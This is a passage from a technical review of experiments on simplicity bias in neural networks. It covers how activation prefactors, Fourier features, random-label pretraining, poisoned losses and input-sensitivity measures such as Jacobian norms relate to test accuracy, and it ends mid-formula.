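The prefactor lets the experimenter vary complexity continuously. Each layer computes φ(α(Wx + b)) instead of φ(Wx + b), where W contains the weights, b contains the biases and the prefactor α is a constant. This is the same as multiplying all weights and biases by α at the start of training, but not afterwards, because the Adam optimizer changes each weight by an amount that depends little on the size of the gradient. Weights that start ten times larger would therefore change ten times more slowly relative to their size. With a prefactor, the stored weights stay small and their relative changes remain about the same.

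The labels in the coloured-digit experiment run from 0 to 1, and the "colour" is a shade of grey. In 3% of the training images, Teney and colleagues replaced the shade that matches the label with a random one. The digit therefore predicts the label slightly more reliably, but the shade is much easier to read. The networks have two layers and a width of 64, and train for 10,000 steps on all the data at once.

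The reported accuracy is 1 minus the mean absolute error, and Teney and colleagues describe 0.5 as equivalent to chance. But an uninformed network would score well above 0.5 on this scale. The table shows the scores of four idealized networks, calculated for ten equally common digits and ten equally common shades.

| What the network reads | Score on the digit test | Score on the colour test |
|---|---|---|
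| Only the digit | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Only the colour | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| The average of both | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Neither (always answers 0.5) | 0.72 | 0.72 |

A network that relies entirely on colour therefore does worse on the digit test than one that ignores the image. A drop of a tenth on this scale is more serious than a drop of ten percentage points in ordinary classification accuracy, because the useful range is much narrower.

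Teney and colleagues tested tanh, Gaussian and sine activations with prefactors from 0 to 4 and reported the scores only in plots. LZ complexity before training rose with the prefactor for all three activations. At small prefactors, the networks learned the colour more easily. Accuracy on the digit peaked at an intermediate prefactor and fell at larger ones. The fall was steepest for sine, whose complexity also rose fastest.

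The rise in accuracy shows that some extra complexity can help when the simplest feature is spurious. Accuracy then falls because too much complexity harms recognition of the digit itself, even though the digit requires a more complex function than the colour does. In a presentation of the study, Teney and colleagues say the location of the peak depends on the task.

This is weaker evidence in one respect than the Boolean experiments, in which Mingard and colleagues stopped every network at zero training error. The digit networks trained for a fixed number of steps, so some of the accuracy loss at large prefactors could come from a worse fit to the training data. The agreement between the three activations makes the complexity explanation plausible, but a comparison at equal training error would test it better.

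### A network with no preferred frequency

Teney and colleagues also built a network without any preference for low frequencies. It computes a sum of waves,

f(x) = Σ aₖ sin(k·x + φₖ),

with one hidden unit for each frequency k. The frequencies are fixed, and training adjusts only the size aₖ and the shift φₖ of each wave. With random parameters all frequencies are equally strong, so the outputs look like white noise. The network is similar in spirit to the unbiased learner in the Boolean experiments, but gradient descent trains it in the usual way.

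On the cameraman photograph, the network perfectly fitted the training pixels, about 1,640 of the 4,096, but its predictions for the rest looked "essentially random". Teney and colleagues judged this by eye and gave no test error. They call the network practically useless because it lacks a complexity bias.

Fourier series explain the failure. A sum of enough waves can produce any picture on the grid, so fitting the training pixels does not constrain the others. Gradient descent does not constrain them either. Correcting one pixel means changing many waves at once, and when all frequencies are equally strong, these changes add up at that pixel and nearly cancel everywhere else. The pixels outside the training set therefore stay close to their random starting values. In a ReLU network, correcting one pixel also moves its neighbours, which helps because neighbouring pixels in photographs are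 usually similar.

This is the study's clearest example of a network that trains easily but generalizes very badly. It also shows that gradient descent alone does not guarantee a simple solution. But because the frequencies are fixed, the optimizer can't learn new features as it might in a deeper network. The optimizer could therefore still help ordinary architectures generalize.

### Input frequencies that are too high

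A less extreme way to raise complexity is to change the input and leave the ReLU network as it is. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, studied networks that represent images and three-dimensional scenes as functions of position. Ordinary networks produce blurred results on such tasks. The remedy is to replace each position v with a list of waves,

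a₁ cos(2πb₁·v), a₁ sin(2πb₁·v), …, aₘ cos(2πbₘ·v), aₘ sin(2πbₘ·v),

and feed this list to the network. The constants b set the frequencies and the constants a set their strengths. In practice, experimenters often draw the frequencies at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so σ is the frequency scale.

Tancik and colleagues explain the effect with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. In very wide networks, the error splits into components that shrink independently during training. Component i shrinks roughly as e^(−ηλᵢt), where η is the learning rate, t is the number of steps and λᵢ is the kernel's strength for that component. For an ordinary network, λᵢ falls so quickly with frequency that fine details take impractically long to learn. Adding strong high-frequency waves to the input raises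 λᵢ for these details, so the network learns them faster.

The same change makes it easier to fit the data with the wrong function. Tancik and colleagues tested this on one-dimensional curves with 256 equally spaced points, training on every eighth point and testing on the other 224. The networks had four layers of 1,024 ReLU units. The input waves had frequencies j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with strengths aⱼ = 1/jᵖ, so a lower p gives more weight to high frequencies. As p decreased, the training loss fell steadily, but the test loss was lowest at p = 1 and rose below it.

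A simple calculation shows how large the loss can become. With 32 equally spaced training points, waves of frequency 1, 31, 33, 63, 65, 95, 97 and 127 have the same values at every point, so all eight fit the data equally well. Kernel regression applied directly to the input waves combines them in proportion to aⱼ².

| p | Share given to the correct wave |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 0 | 12.5% |

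At p = 0, where the network has no frequency bias, the eight waves add up to the correct value at every training point and to exactly zero at all 224 test points. Putting a ReLU network on top of the input waves changes the percentages, but Tancik and colleagues found that the kernel calculation accurately predicted how their trained networks behaved.

The highest usable frequency scale, σ, depends on the target. *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features* (2021) notes that Tancik and colleagues could fit fine image details with σ between 1 and 10. In *On the eigenvector bias of Fourier feature networks* (2020), σ = 10 was too high for a smooth curve, sin(πx) + sin(2πx). After 1,000 epochs of training on 20 points, the network matched every point almost perfectly but oscillated rapidly between them instead of following the curve.

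Depth strengthens the effect here too. Calculations for a two-layer network suggested that it could learn high frequencies only if σ reached 100 to 1,000. With three hidden layers, *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features* obtained a realistic range of 1 to 10.

In these tests the experimenters know how much high-frequency content they put into the kernel, but they do not report a complexity score for the trained function. Still, the oscillations between training points are direct evidence that the functions became more complex. The inputs have only one dimension and the training points are evenly spaced, so the results may not carry over to images, which have thousands of dimensions and lie far apart.

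### Transformers and LSTMs

Bhattamishra and colleagues compared two complete architectures that differ in simplicity bias. A transformer processes all positions of a sequence together, while a long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory. The researchers measured complexity by sensitivity, the probability that flipping one randomly chosen bit of a random input changes the output. Sensitivity is 0 for a constant function, about 0.5 for a typical random function, and 1 for parity, because flipping any bit changes the parity.

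When Bhattamishra and colleagues drew weights uniformly between −10 and 10, random transformers had much lower sensitivity than random LSTMs. With standard initial weights, both had low sensitivity, though the transformers' was still somewhat lower. After training on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels, both architectures reached zero training error, but the transformers consistently learned less sensitive functions.

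The accuracy tests used sparse functions, whose output depends on only a few bits of the input. If the output depends on k of n bits, the sensitivity is at most k/n. For example, the parity of 4 bits in a 40-bit string has a sensitivity of 0.1. In some runs, Bhattamishra and colleagues flipped some of the training labels but kept the test labels correct.

| Task | Flipped training labels | Transformer accuracy on new strings | LSTM accuracy on new strings |
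|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 4 of 40 bits | None | High | About 50% |
| Parity of 4 of 40 bits | 5–20% | 100% | About 50% |
| Random functions of 5 of 50 bits | 10% | 100% | Mostly below 75% |
| Majority of 5 bits in long strings | 10–30% | Near 100% | Below 75% |
| Parity of all 40 bits | None | Poor | High |

The LSTMs reached 100% training accuracy on the sparse tasks even when they did no better than chance on new strings. In those cases, the functions they learned were much more sensitive than the target function.

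With 10% of the labels flipped, the transformers' training accuracy levelled off at 90% because they learned the true rule and did not fit the wrong labels. The LSTMs fitted both the correct and the wrong labels, so these runs do not compare two zero-error fits. Memorizing the wrong labels can't by itself explain the LSTMs' poor results. There are about a trillion 40-bit strings and only 30,000 were in the training set, so a network could store every wrong label as an exception and still be right on nearly all new strings. The runs with correct labels confirm that the LSTMs failed to find the rule at all.

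The result reversed for parity of all 40 bits, which has the highest possible sensitivity. The LSTMs generalized well, while the transformers struggled even to fit the training data. Random networks showed a similar difference. Among 10 million random LSTMs with five-bit inputs, about one in 30,000 computed parity, compared with about one in four billion if all functions were equally likely. None of 10 million random transformers did. An LSTM can compute parity with a single bit of memory that it flips at every 1, so its advantage probably comes from being well suited to this function rather than from a general bias toward complex ones.

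The comparison between transformers and LSTMs can't show why the LSTMs lost accuracy. LSTMs rely on gates, which raised complexity in Teney and colleagues' feedforward networks, but they also differ from transformers in how they move information along a sequence. Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the low-sensitivity bias does not directly explain the transformers' success on sparse functions, and that they do not know why the LSTMs overfit.

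The transformers' advantage over LSTMs also has limits. With 1,000 training examples, the transformers overfitted the 4-of-40 parity task in every run, although 2,500 examples could be enough. They did not generalize well on functions of 5 bits in 100-bit strings. Both architectures learned sparse parity on 20-bit strings, and they performed about equally on sparse tasks with strings of varying length. On two datasets for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the trained transformers were not less sensitive than the LSTMs.

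## Steering training into complex solutions without changing the network

In other experiments, researchers keep the architecture and training set fixed and steer the network towards a different zero-error fit, either by choosing the starting weights or by adding a term to the loss. This avoids some of the side effects of new activation functions and larger random weights.

### Fitting random labels first

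Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, asked whether SGD still finds a solution that generalizes when it starts from a network that has memorized meaningless labels. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Make R copies of every training image, and set a random N% of the pixels in each copy to zero.
2. Give every copy a random label.
3. Train the network from random weights until it fits all these labels, or until it stops improving.
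4. Keep the weights and train on the original images with the correct labels.

The first three steps never use the correct labels, so the experimenters can build a bad starting point without knowing the task.

Liu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network to separate two clouds of 50 points each. Starting from random weights, SGD produced a boundary about as far from both clouds as possible. Training first on random labels produced an extremely intricate boundary, which remained intricate and close to many of the points after training on the correct labels.

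The main experiments used four convolutional networks, the usual type for images: VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet40. Liu and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), CINIC-10 (90,000 training images) and a reduced version of ImageNet (about 123,000). With plain SGD, nearly all the networks reached 100% training accuracy on the correct labels equally fast from either starting point. Networks first trained on random labels had test accuracy up to 40 percentage points lower. The drop was largest on CIFAR-100 and smallest for DenseNet, and it grew with the number of randomly labelled copies of each image.

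Liu and colleagues then added three common techniques to SGD. Weight decay penalizes large weights, data augmentation randomly crops and flips the training images, and momentum adds a share of the previous steps to each new one. The table shows the test accuracy of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs.

| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Start fitted to random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
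| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Weight decay or augmentation alone reduces the gap from 29 points to about 4, and all three aids together remove it. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularization, meaning any deliberate pressure towards simpler models, matters far more than researchers had assumed. Regularization makes complex models look worse even when they are far from fitting the data, so SGD moves away from them.

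The momentum result fits this conclusion poorly, because momentum by itself closes almost the whole accuracy gap without penalizing complex models. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.9, so each gradient eventually moves the weights by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times as much as in plain SGD. These larger steps may explain how the network escapes its bad start. Liu and colleagues note that an enormous learning rate for a few iterations could force plain SGD out of a bad start, and they kept to standard learning rates to rule this out.

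In the first row of the table, plain SGD from random weights reaches 84.8% without any of the aids, so an ordinary network can generalize without regularization. Regularization is necessary only when training starts from bad initial weights.

Liu and colleagues measured the distance the weights moved in training as ‖W₁ − W₂‖ / ‖W₂‖, where W₁ are the starting weights and W₂ the final ones. With plain SGD, ResNet18 moved 0.95 from random weights to a solution for CIFAR-10, but only 0.21 from weights fitted to random labels. SGD apparently changed the bad network only enough to fit the correct labels. With all three aids, the distance from the bad start was 12.4, which Liu and colleagues interpret as an escape. But the measure divides by the size of the final weights, so a value of 12.4 means the starting weights were at least 11.4 times as large as the final ones. Much of this distance must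 therefore be shrinkage, which weight decay causes directly.

The evidence that the badly started networks compute complex functions is indirect. Apart from the picture of the two clouds, Liu and colleagues report that these networks had larger weights and made more errors when pixels were changed slightly to increase the loss. Weight size does not measure function complexity, though the response to changed pixels is a form of input sensitivity. Liu and colleagues did not compute Fourier or LZ complexity.

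### Rewarding wrong answers

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, start from ordinary random weights and change the loss. They add a "poison" set of further examples from the same source as the training data, and minimize

L = (1 − β) × average of −log p over the training set + β × average of −log(1 − p) over the poison set,

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The poison factor β is the share of poison examples in each batch. A training example costs little when p is close to 1, and a poison example costs little when p is close to 0. If the network gives the correct label of a poison example a probability of 0.99, the example costs 4.6 before weighting by β, but at a probability of 0.01 it costs only 0.01. A large enough network can satisfy both demands, so it still fits the training set perfectly.

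Huang and colleagues tested this on SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street, because it comes with 531,000 extra images that can serve as poison. A ResNet-18 trained normally reached 97.1% test accuracy. When they added the poison term and kept the initial weights and other settings the same, test accuracy was 28.2%. Both networks had 100% training accuracy.

They also trained a six-layer network to separate two interleaved spirals, where they could plot the boundary between the classes. Normal training left a wide gap between the boundary and the training points. In the poisoned network, many training points sat on small islands or at the tips of narrow peninsulas, surrounded by area assigned to the other class. This happens because the poison examples lie among the training examples, so the boundary has to wind between them to classify the training examples correctly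 and the poison examples incorrectly.

Huang and colleagues also interrupted a normal run at regular intervals and switched to the poisoned loss. Each time, they found a nearby solution with almost perfect training accuracy but a test accuracy below 53% (guessing gives 50%). The normal run ended at 98.5%.

The poisoned loss shows that such solutions exist, but it is weak evidence that complexity causes errors. The added term rewards wrong answers on data like the test data, so it trains the network directly for low test accuracy, and the intricate boundary is a by-product. The extra examples also carry information that the normal run doesn't have. The accuracy loss in the experiment by Liu and colleagues is more informative because the final stage of training rewards only correct answers on the original images.

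According to Huang and colleagues, normal training avoids bad solutions because the basins around them take up far less of weight space than the basins around good ones. They define a solution's basin as the surrounding region where the loss stays below 0.1, and estimate its volume by measuring how far it extends in 3,000 random directions. On SVHN, the basins of good solutions had at least 10^10,000 times the volume of those of bad solutions. Small differences in width can produce ratios this large because networks have so many parameters. The ResNet-18 they used on CIFAR-10 has 269,722, so a basin 10% wider in every direction would have 1.1^269,722, or about 10^11,000, times the volume.

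In a wide basin, also called a flat minimum, the loss changes little when the weights change. Flatness does not always accompany good generalization. Ramasinghe, MacDonald and colleagues (2022), in *How You Start Matters for Generalization*, found that flatter minima generalized better in ReLU networks, but found the opposite in networks with a Gaussian activation. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) adds that earlier comparisons of basin volume included solutions poisoned with wrong labels, but not solutions from larger sets of correctly labelled data.

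### Random search without gradients

If good solutions fill most of the weight space that fits the data, a search that ignores gradients should find them too. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested this with guess-and-check, which repeatedly draws all the weights uniformly at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. They also used Pattern Search, which tries small changes to the weights and keeps those that lower the loss.

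With few training examples, these methods generalized about as well as SGD, including in a test of telling two kinds of handwritten digit apart after 16 examples. Guess-and-check can't handle many more examples than that. If random networks assigned two labels by independent coin tosses, one in 65,536 would fit 16 examples, and about one in 10³⁰ would fit 100. A simplicity bias improves these odds when the labels have a simple pattern, but not enough to make guess-and-check practical for thousands of images.

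Chiang and colleagues compared networks with similar training loss, after adjusting for the fact that a network can lower its loss simply by scaling up its outputs. Without this matching, SGD does much better. So their result shows only that SGD has little advantage among solutions that fit equally well. SGD could still have an advantage in reaching a better fit.

Random search does not always generalize as well as SGD, as Peleg and Hein's experiments suggested. The later theoretical study *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* examines matrix factorization, a simplified setting in which the model is a product of matrices. It proves that guess-and-check, a form of random search, generalizes worse as these matrices become wider and better as their number grows.

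Teney and colleagues accept the result of Chiang and colleagues but disagree that the loss landscape explains it. In *Neural Redshift*, they report that random search still works when a squared error replaces the usual classification loss, but fails when their network without a preferred frequency replaces the ordinary one. Random ReLU networks nearly always compute simple functions, and a simple function that fits the training examples will probably also be right about similar ones. The unbiased network's random functions resemble noise, so happening to fit the training examples doesn't make one more likely to be right about others.

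This is a strong reply in principle, because guess-and-check can only return functions that random weights already produce. It also explains why bad solutions are almost never found by chance, even though they can lie next to every point of a normal training run. But Teney and colleagues state the result in a single sentence and give no accuracies for it. They used gradient descent in their published demonstration that the unbiased network fails.

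### Whether a complex start persists

In Liu and colleagues' networks, the effects of a bad start lasted through hundreds of passes over the data. Ramasinghe and colleagues think that this is typical and that complexity at the start of training directly influences the final solution. Teney and colleagues say this claim has been disproved.

The clearest example from Ramasinghe and colleagues has one input and one output. They trained a ReLU network on points spaced one unit apart on the slow wave sin(πx). The network recovered the slow wave when it started from ordinary random weights. They then pretrained a network on the fast wave sin(10πx) and trained it on the same points. This network also fitted the points, but it kept the fast wave and oscillated between them.

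The fast wave completes exactly five cycles between neighbouring training points, so it has the same value at all of them and affects the training error only through that constant. The network only has to add the slow wave, and gradient descent stops once the error is zero. *Understanding training and generalization in deep learning by Fourier analysis* (2018) describes the general principle that gradient descent does not push frequency components above the range fixed by the training data in any particular direction, so those that are large at initialization can survive training.

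The activation function matters here only because it affects the network's initial frequencies. Ramasinghe and colleagues found that a network with Gaussian activations also oscillated between the points after a common initialization that gave it high frequencies, but recovered the slow wave when they drew its initial weights from a narrow distribution. These one-dimensional tests can't show that smoothness improves accuracy, because the researchers define good generalization in them as a smooth curve.

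Their experiment with images avoids this problem. They pretrained nine networks on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels, then trained them on the correct labels without data augmentation. All nine reached 100% training accuracy but had lower test accuracy than the same networks trained from random weights. The drops in accuracy ranged from 6 points for DenseNet (86.7% to 80.9%) to 37 for ConvMixer (86.7% to 49.3%). ResNet-18 lost 13 points, less than half of what Liu and colleagues found. The extra noisy copies that Liu and colleagues used may explain this difference, since they found that more copies do more harm.

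Teney and colleagues argue instead that an architecture's preferred complexity affects both the untrained and the trained network, so the two can be similar without one causing the other. To test this, they trained ReLU and tanh networks on high-frequency two-dimensional waves, then on lower-frequency waves with another orientation. The high frequencies remained early in the second stage, much more so in the tanh networks, but disappeared with enough further training.

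They also shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer before the second stage. The ReLU networks then showed no sign of the rapid waves, while the tanh networks still did. This matches the shuffling test on the cameraman photograph. Teney and colleagues describe these results as preliminary and suspect that Ramasinghe and colleagues stopped training too early.

More training would not help in the one-dimensional example, because the network already fits every point and the gradient is zero. Too little training also does not easily explain the results of Liu and colleagues, who trained for 350 passes over CIFAR-10 and saw test accuracy level off far below normal. Three differences in setup seem more important.

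- **What the later data constrain.** Leftover fast waves raise the training error only if the training points are dense enough to reveal them. Teney and colleagues don't state how densely they sampled the slower waves, but dense sampling would explain why the fast ones vanished. In the example with sparse points, nothing removes them. Image datasets are also sparse in this sense.
- **The optimizer.** Liu and colleagues found a lasting effect with plain SGD and almost none with momentum. Teney and colleagues used Adam, which includes momentum, in their other experiments with such networks. If they used it here as well, their result agrees with the momentum row of the table.
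- **How far training moves the weights.** Zhang and Xu (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, proved that very wide networks whose weights barely move end at the zero-error solution nearest to their starting point. They also proved that a random non-zero output at the start increases the error on new data. The short distance that plain SGD travelled from the bad start resembles this case, although the theorem concerns regression.

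Long training on demanding data may weaken the effect in other settings too. *Frequency and Generalisation of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that networks that started with low frequencies and networks that started with high ones had very similar frequencies after training. Reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, is very different from fitting a fixed set of labels, so this result may not hold for images.

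The common-cause explanation can't account for the losses after random-label pretraining, because Liu and colleagues changed only the starting weights and kept the architecture, training images and optimizer the same. Test accuracy fell by 29 points, so the starting weights have a causal effect under those conditions, even if that effect fades under others.

It is less clear which property of the starting weights lowers accuracy. Fitting random labels makes the function complex, but it may also enlarge the weights or damage the features the network would otherwise learn. Shuffling the weights within each layer before the final stage, as Teney and colleagues did, would help separate these causes because it would preserve only the sizes of the weights. Liu and colleagues do not report this control.

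## Input sensitivity as a predictor of test accuracy

Liu and colleagues found that their badly started networks were less accurate and also made more errors after small changes to the pixels. This input sensitivity is easy to measure in large image networks, where LZ and Fourier complexity are hard to apply, so several groups have studied whether it predicts accuracy among ordinarily trained networks. Most of these studies look for correlations without changing sensitivity directly, so they are weaker evidence about causes than the experiments with random-label starts, but they cover many more networks.

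### The Jacobian norm and its scale problem

In a network with d input values and n outputs, let J_ij be the rate at which output i changes with input value j. The n × d table of these rates at an input x is the input-output Jacobian, J(x). Its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

‖J(x)‖_F = √(Σ J_ij²).

Adding independent random noise with a small variance ε to every input value changes the output by an average squared distance of about ε‖J(x)‖_F².

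A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Researchers can measure sensitivity by differentiating either the logits or the probabilities with respect to the input, and one measure can rise while the other falls. With two classes, only the difference z between the two logits matters. The probability of one class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and its derivative is p(1 − p) times the slope of z. The table shows what happens when all logits triple, for example because the last layer's weights triple.

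| Input | Logits | Logit difference | Logit derivative | Probability | Probability derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the class boundary | Original | 2 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| Away from the class boundary | Tripled | 6 | 3 | 0.998 | 0.0074 |
| On the class boundary | Original | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| On the class boundary | Tripled | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Away from the boundary, the logit derivative triples while the probability derivative falls by a factor of 14. The network predicts the same class for every input, so its accuracy does not change. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, keeps falling as the logits grow, even after the network classifies every training example correctly. Two networks with the same accuracy can therefore have different Jacobian norms just because one trained for longer.

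Dividing the slope of the logit difference by the difference itself would remove the problem. In the example, this gives 0.5 both before and after tripling, so the input has to move about two units before the predicted class changes. The main studies of the Jacobian norm do not use this ratio.

### Thousands of fully connected networks

Novak, Bahri and colleagues founded this line of work with *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018). They computed the norm of the Jacobian of the network's output probabilities with respect to its input, then averaged it over 10,000 test images, which requires the images but not their labels. They report in a footnote that using logits instead of probabilities predicted test performance less well.

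The study's largest experiment covered 335,671 fully connected networks, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with randomly chosen settings. Widths ranged from 1 to 65,536 units, depths from 2 to 65 layers, and initial weights from half to eight times the usual size. The networks also varied across five activation functions and five optimizers. A smaller experiment added MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, for a total of four datasets.

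For the main comparison, Novak and colleagues kept only networks with 100% training accuracy, or at least 99.9% on CIFAR-100. That left 2,160 networks on CIFAR-10 and 2,097 on CIFAR-100. On all four datasets, networks with a lower Jacobian norm had a smaller generalization gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. When training accuracy is 100%, the gap equals the test error, so a lower norm also went with higher test accuracy. They call the relationship strong, but they show it in scatter plots and give no correlation coefficients in the text.

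The network that generalized best on CIFAR-10 had around 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data, so assuming that networks with fewer parameters generalize better would have given the wrong ranking. Novak and colleagues conjecture that large networks have more solutions that are insensitive to input changes, while small ones need extreme weights to fit every example.

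A ReLU network is linear in pieces, and a second measure of irregularity counts how many times the network moves from one piece to another as an image shifts sideways. This count did not generally correlate with the gap between training and test accuracy across networks of different sizes, because networks with more units have more pieces.

To see how particular training choices affect sensitivity, Novak and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting. The gap and the Jacobian norm were both smaller with correct labels than with random ones, with data augmentation than without, with ReLU than with a saturating activation, and with small batches than with the full training set. Some of these pairs are more informative than others:

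- **Random labels.** Test accuracy is at chance whatever function the network learns, so this comparison can't show that lower sensitivity would help.
- **Full-batch training.** These runs used L-BFGS, a different optimization algorithm, so more than the batch size changed.
- **Augmentation.** Few of the augmented networks reached 100% accuracy on the original training images, which by itself shrinks the gap. Novak and colleagues checked that they all had higher test accuracy than their counterparts.

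The norm also depends strongly on where it is measured. Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and measured the norm along closed paths through the space of images. It dropped sharply near each digit on paths through three training digits, but stayed uniform on random paths. It was also lower between digits of the same class than between digits of different classes. A network can therefore be very sensitive to meaningless images but stable on the images it has to classify.

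### Predicting errors on single images

Novak and colleagues also asked whether the norm at one test image predicts the loss on that image. Assuming the logits change about equally fast everywhere, they show that the derivative of the correct class's probability p is roughly proportional to p(1 − p).

| Probability p of the correct class | Loss (−log p) | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
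| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.001 |

The derivative is equally small whether the network is confidently right or confidently wrong. Consistent with this, the trained networks misclassified some images whose norms were many orders of magnitude lower than those of correctly classified images, although they also misclassified most of the images with the highest norms.

A network with low confidence on many test images has a high average norm even if its logits change no faster than those of other networks, and it is likely to make more errors. The norm may therefore predict accuracy partly because it measures confidence, which would also explain why the logit version predicted accuracy less well.

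After long training, a network with zero training error gives nearly every training label a probability close to 1, so the derivatives of its probabilities with respect to the input are close to zero at training images, regardless of how the network behaves elsewhere. Studies that measure sensitivity at training images therefore generally differentiate the logits instead, and have to account for the logits' arbitrary scale.

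### Sensitivity as networks get wider

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, introduced geometric complexity, the average squared Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian over the N training inputs:

GC = (1/N) Σ ‖J(x)‖_F².

Geometric complexity, which measures how sensitive a network's output is to changes in its input, is zero for a constant function. For a linear function f(x) = Ax + b, it equals the sum of the squared entries of A and does not depend on the data. Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 until the training loss was zero. Higher learning rates and smaller batches both lowered geometric complexity and raised test accuracy.

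In double descent, test error falls as a network gets wider, rises to a peak around the interpolation threshold, and then falls again. The interpolation threshold is the width at which the network can just fit every training example. In experiments that varied width, geometric complexity rose and fell in the same way.

Two other groups found the same pattern with estimates of the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. Both used the operator norm of the network's Jacobian, which measures the most the network can stretch a small change to a given input. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, trained convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers on CIFAR images, with up to 20% of the training labels corrupted. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects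 about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, used the largest norm across the training points as their estimate and obtained similar curves for several architectures and datasets.

| Study | Outputs | Inputs | How the values are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak and colleagues | Probabilities | Test | Mean Frobenius norm |
| Dherin and colleagues | Logits | Training | Mean squared Frobenius norm |
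| Gamba and colleagues | Logits | Training | Root mean square of the operator norm |
| Khromov and Singh | Logits | Training | Largest operator norm |

Logit scale alone probably doesn't explain these curves. Khromov and Singh also found them with a squared-error loss, which has fixed targets and so doesn't drive the outputs to grow without limit. The choice of inputs also seems to matter little, since Gamba and colleagues found the same peak on test images and on random noise.

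The experiments also show that low sensitivity is not enough for high accuracy. Before training, a network's outputs hardly depend on its input, and its accuracy is at chance. The network has to become more sensitive to fit the data. In one of Khromov and Singh's tests, sensitivity grew 63-fold during training in a network 256 units wide and 40-fold in one 65,536 units wide. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers and LSTMs also become more sensitive during training. When Dherin and colleagues plotted geometric complexity against test loss, they got a U-shaped curve, so the lowest complexity did not give the lowest loss.

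Incorrect training labels can raise or lower sensitivity. Novak and colleagues found that random labels raised it, while Dherin and colleagues found that label noise lowered geometric complexity. Khromov and Singh offer an explanation that covers both results. As long as a network can memorize the wrong labels, more of them make its function more irregular. When there are too many to memorize, the function becomes smoother. For example, if the labels are +1 and −1 at random and the network can't memorize them, its best output is 0 everywhere, which has zero sensitivity. In their convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, sensitivity rose and then fell as they shuffled more labels. Dherin and colleagues instead attribute their result to a smoothing effect of noisy labels on SGD, so the explanation may not apply to their networks.

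### Comparisons with other measures

All the double-descent experiments vary width, which could affect both sensitivity and accuracy without either affecting the other. For this reason, in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues criticize studies that change only one or two settings. They also consider training on random labels an artificial way of producing networks that generalize badly. In their framework, a proper complexity measure can use the training data but not held-out data, which excludes the version of sensitivity that Novak and colleagues compute on test images.

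Jiang and colleagues trained over 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, weight decay, width and optimizer. They stopped each run when the cross-entropy loss reached a fixed value, which also limits differences in logit scale. They scored 40 measures by how well each ranked the networks by generalization gap. A pair of networks counts as +1 if the one with the higher measure has the larger gap and −1 if it has the smaller gap. The average over all pairs, known as Kendall's τ, is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for an uninformative one.

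A measure can score well on τ for a trivial reason. One that ranked networks by depth alone, with ties broken at random, would score 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compute τ separately among networks that differ in only one setting, then average the results over the seven settings. The depth measure gets 0.11 on this stricter score.

The study's families of measures do not include the Jacobian norm at the data. The closest is the product of the layers' spectral norms, where a layer's spectral norm is the most it can stretch any input. This product is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network. It had a very strong negative correlation with the generalization gap, so networks with a larger product tended to generalize better. The best measures overall were based on sharpness, the opposite of flatness.

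The poor result for the product is little evidence about the Jacobian norm, because the two can differ enormously. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh found that the product and their estimate from the data differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a small two-dimensional example, where they could check a million points, the largest norm was about 144, while the estimate from the training points was 136 and the product was 389.

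Experiments that vary only width can be misleading. Gamba and colleagues found that the product also rises and falls with test error as networks get wider, but the correlation had the wrong sign when Jiang and colleagues varied seven settings. No comparison this broad has tested geometric complexity or the Lipschitz estimates from the data, so they too might predict test error only when width varies.

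The strong result for sharpness gives some indirect support to input sensitivity. Gamba and colleagues proved that

mean ‖∂f/∂x‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / x_min²) × mean ‖∂f/∂θ‖²,

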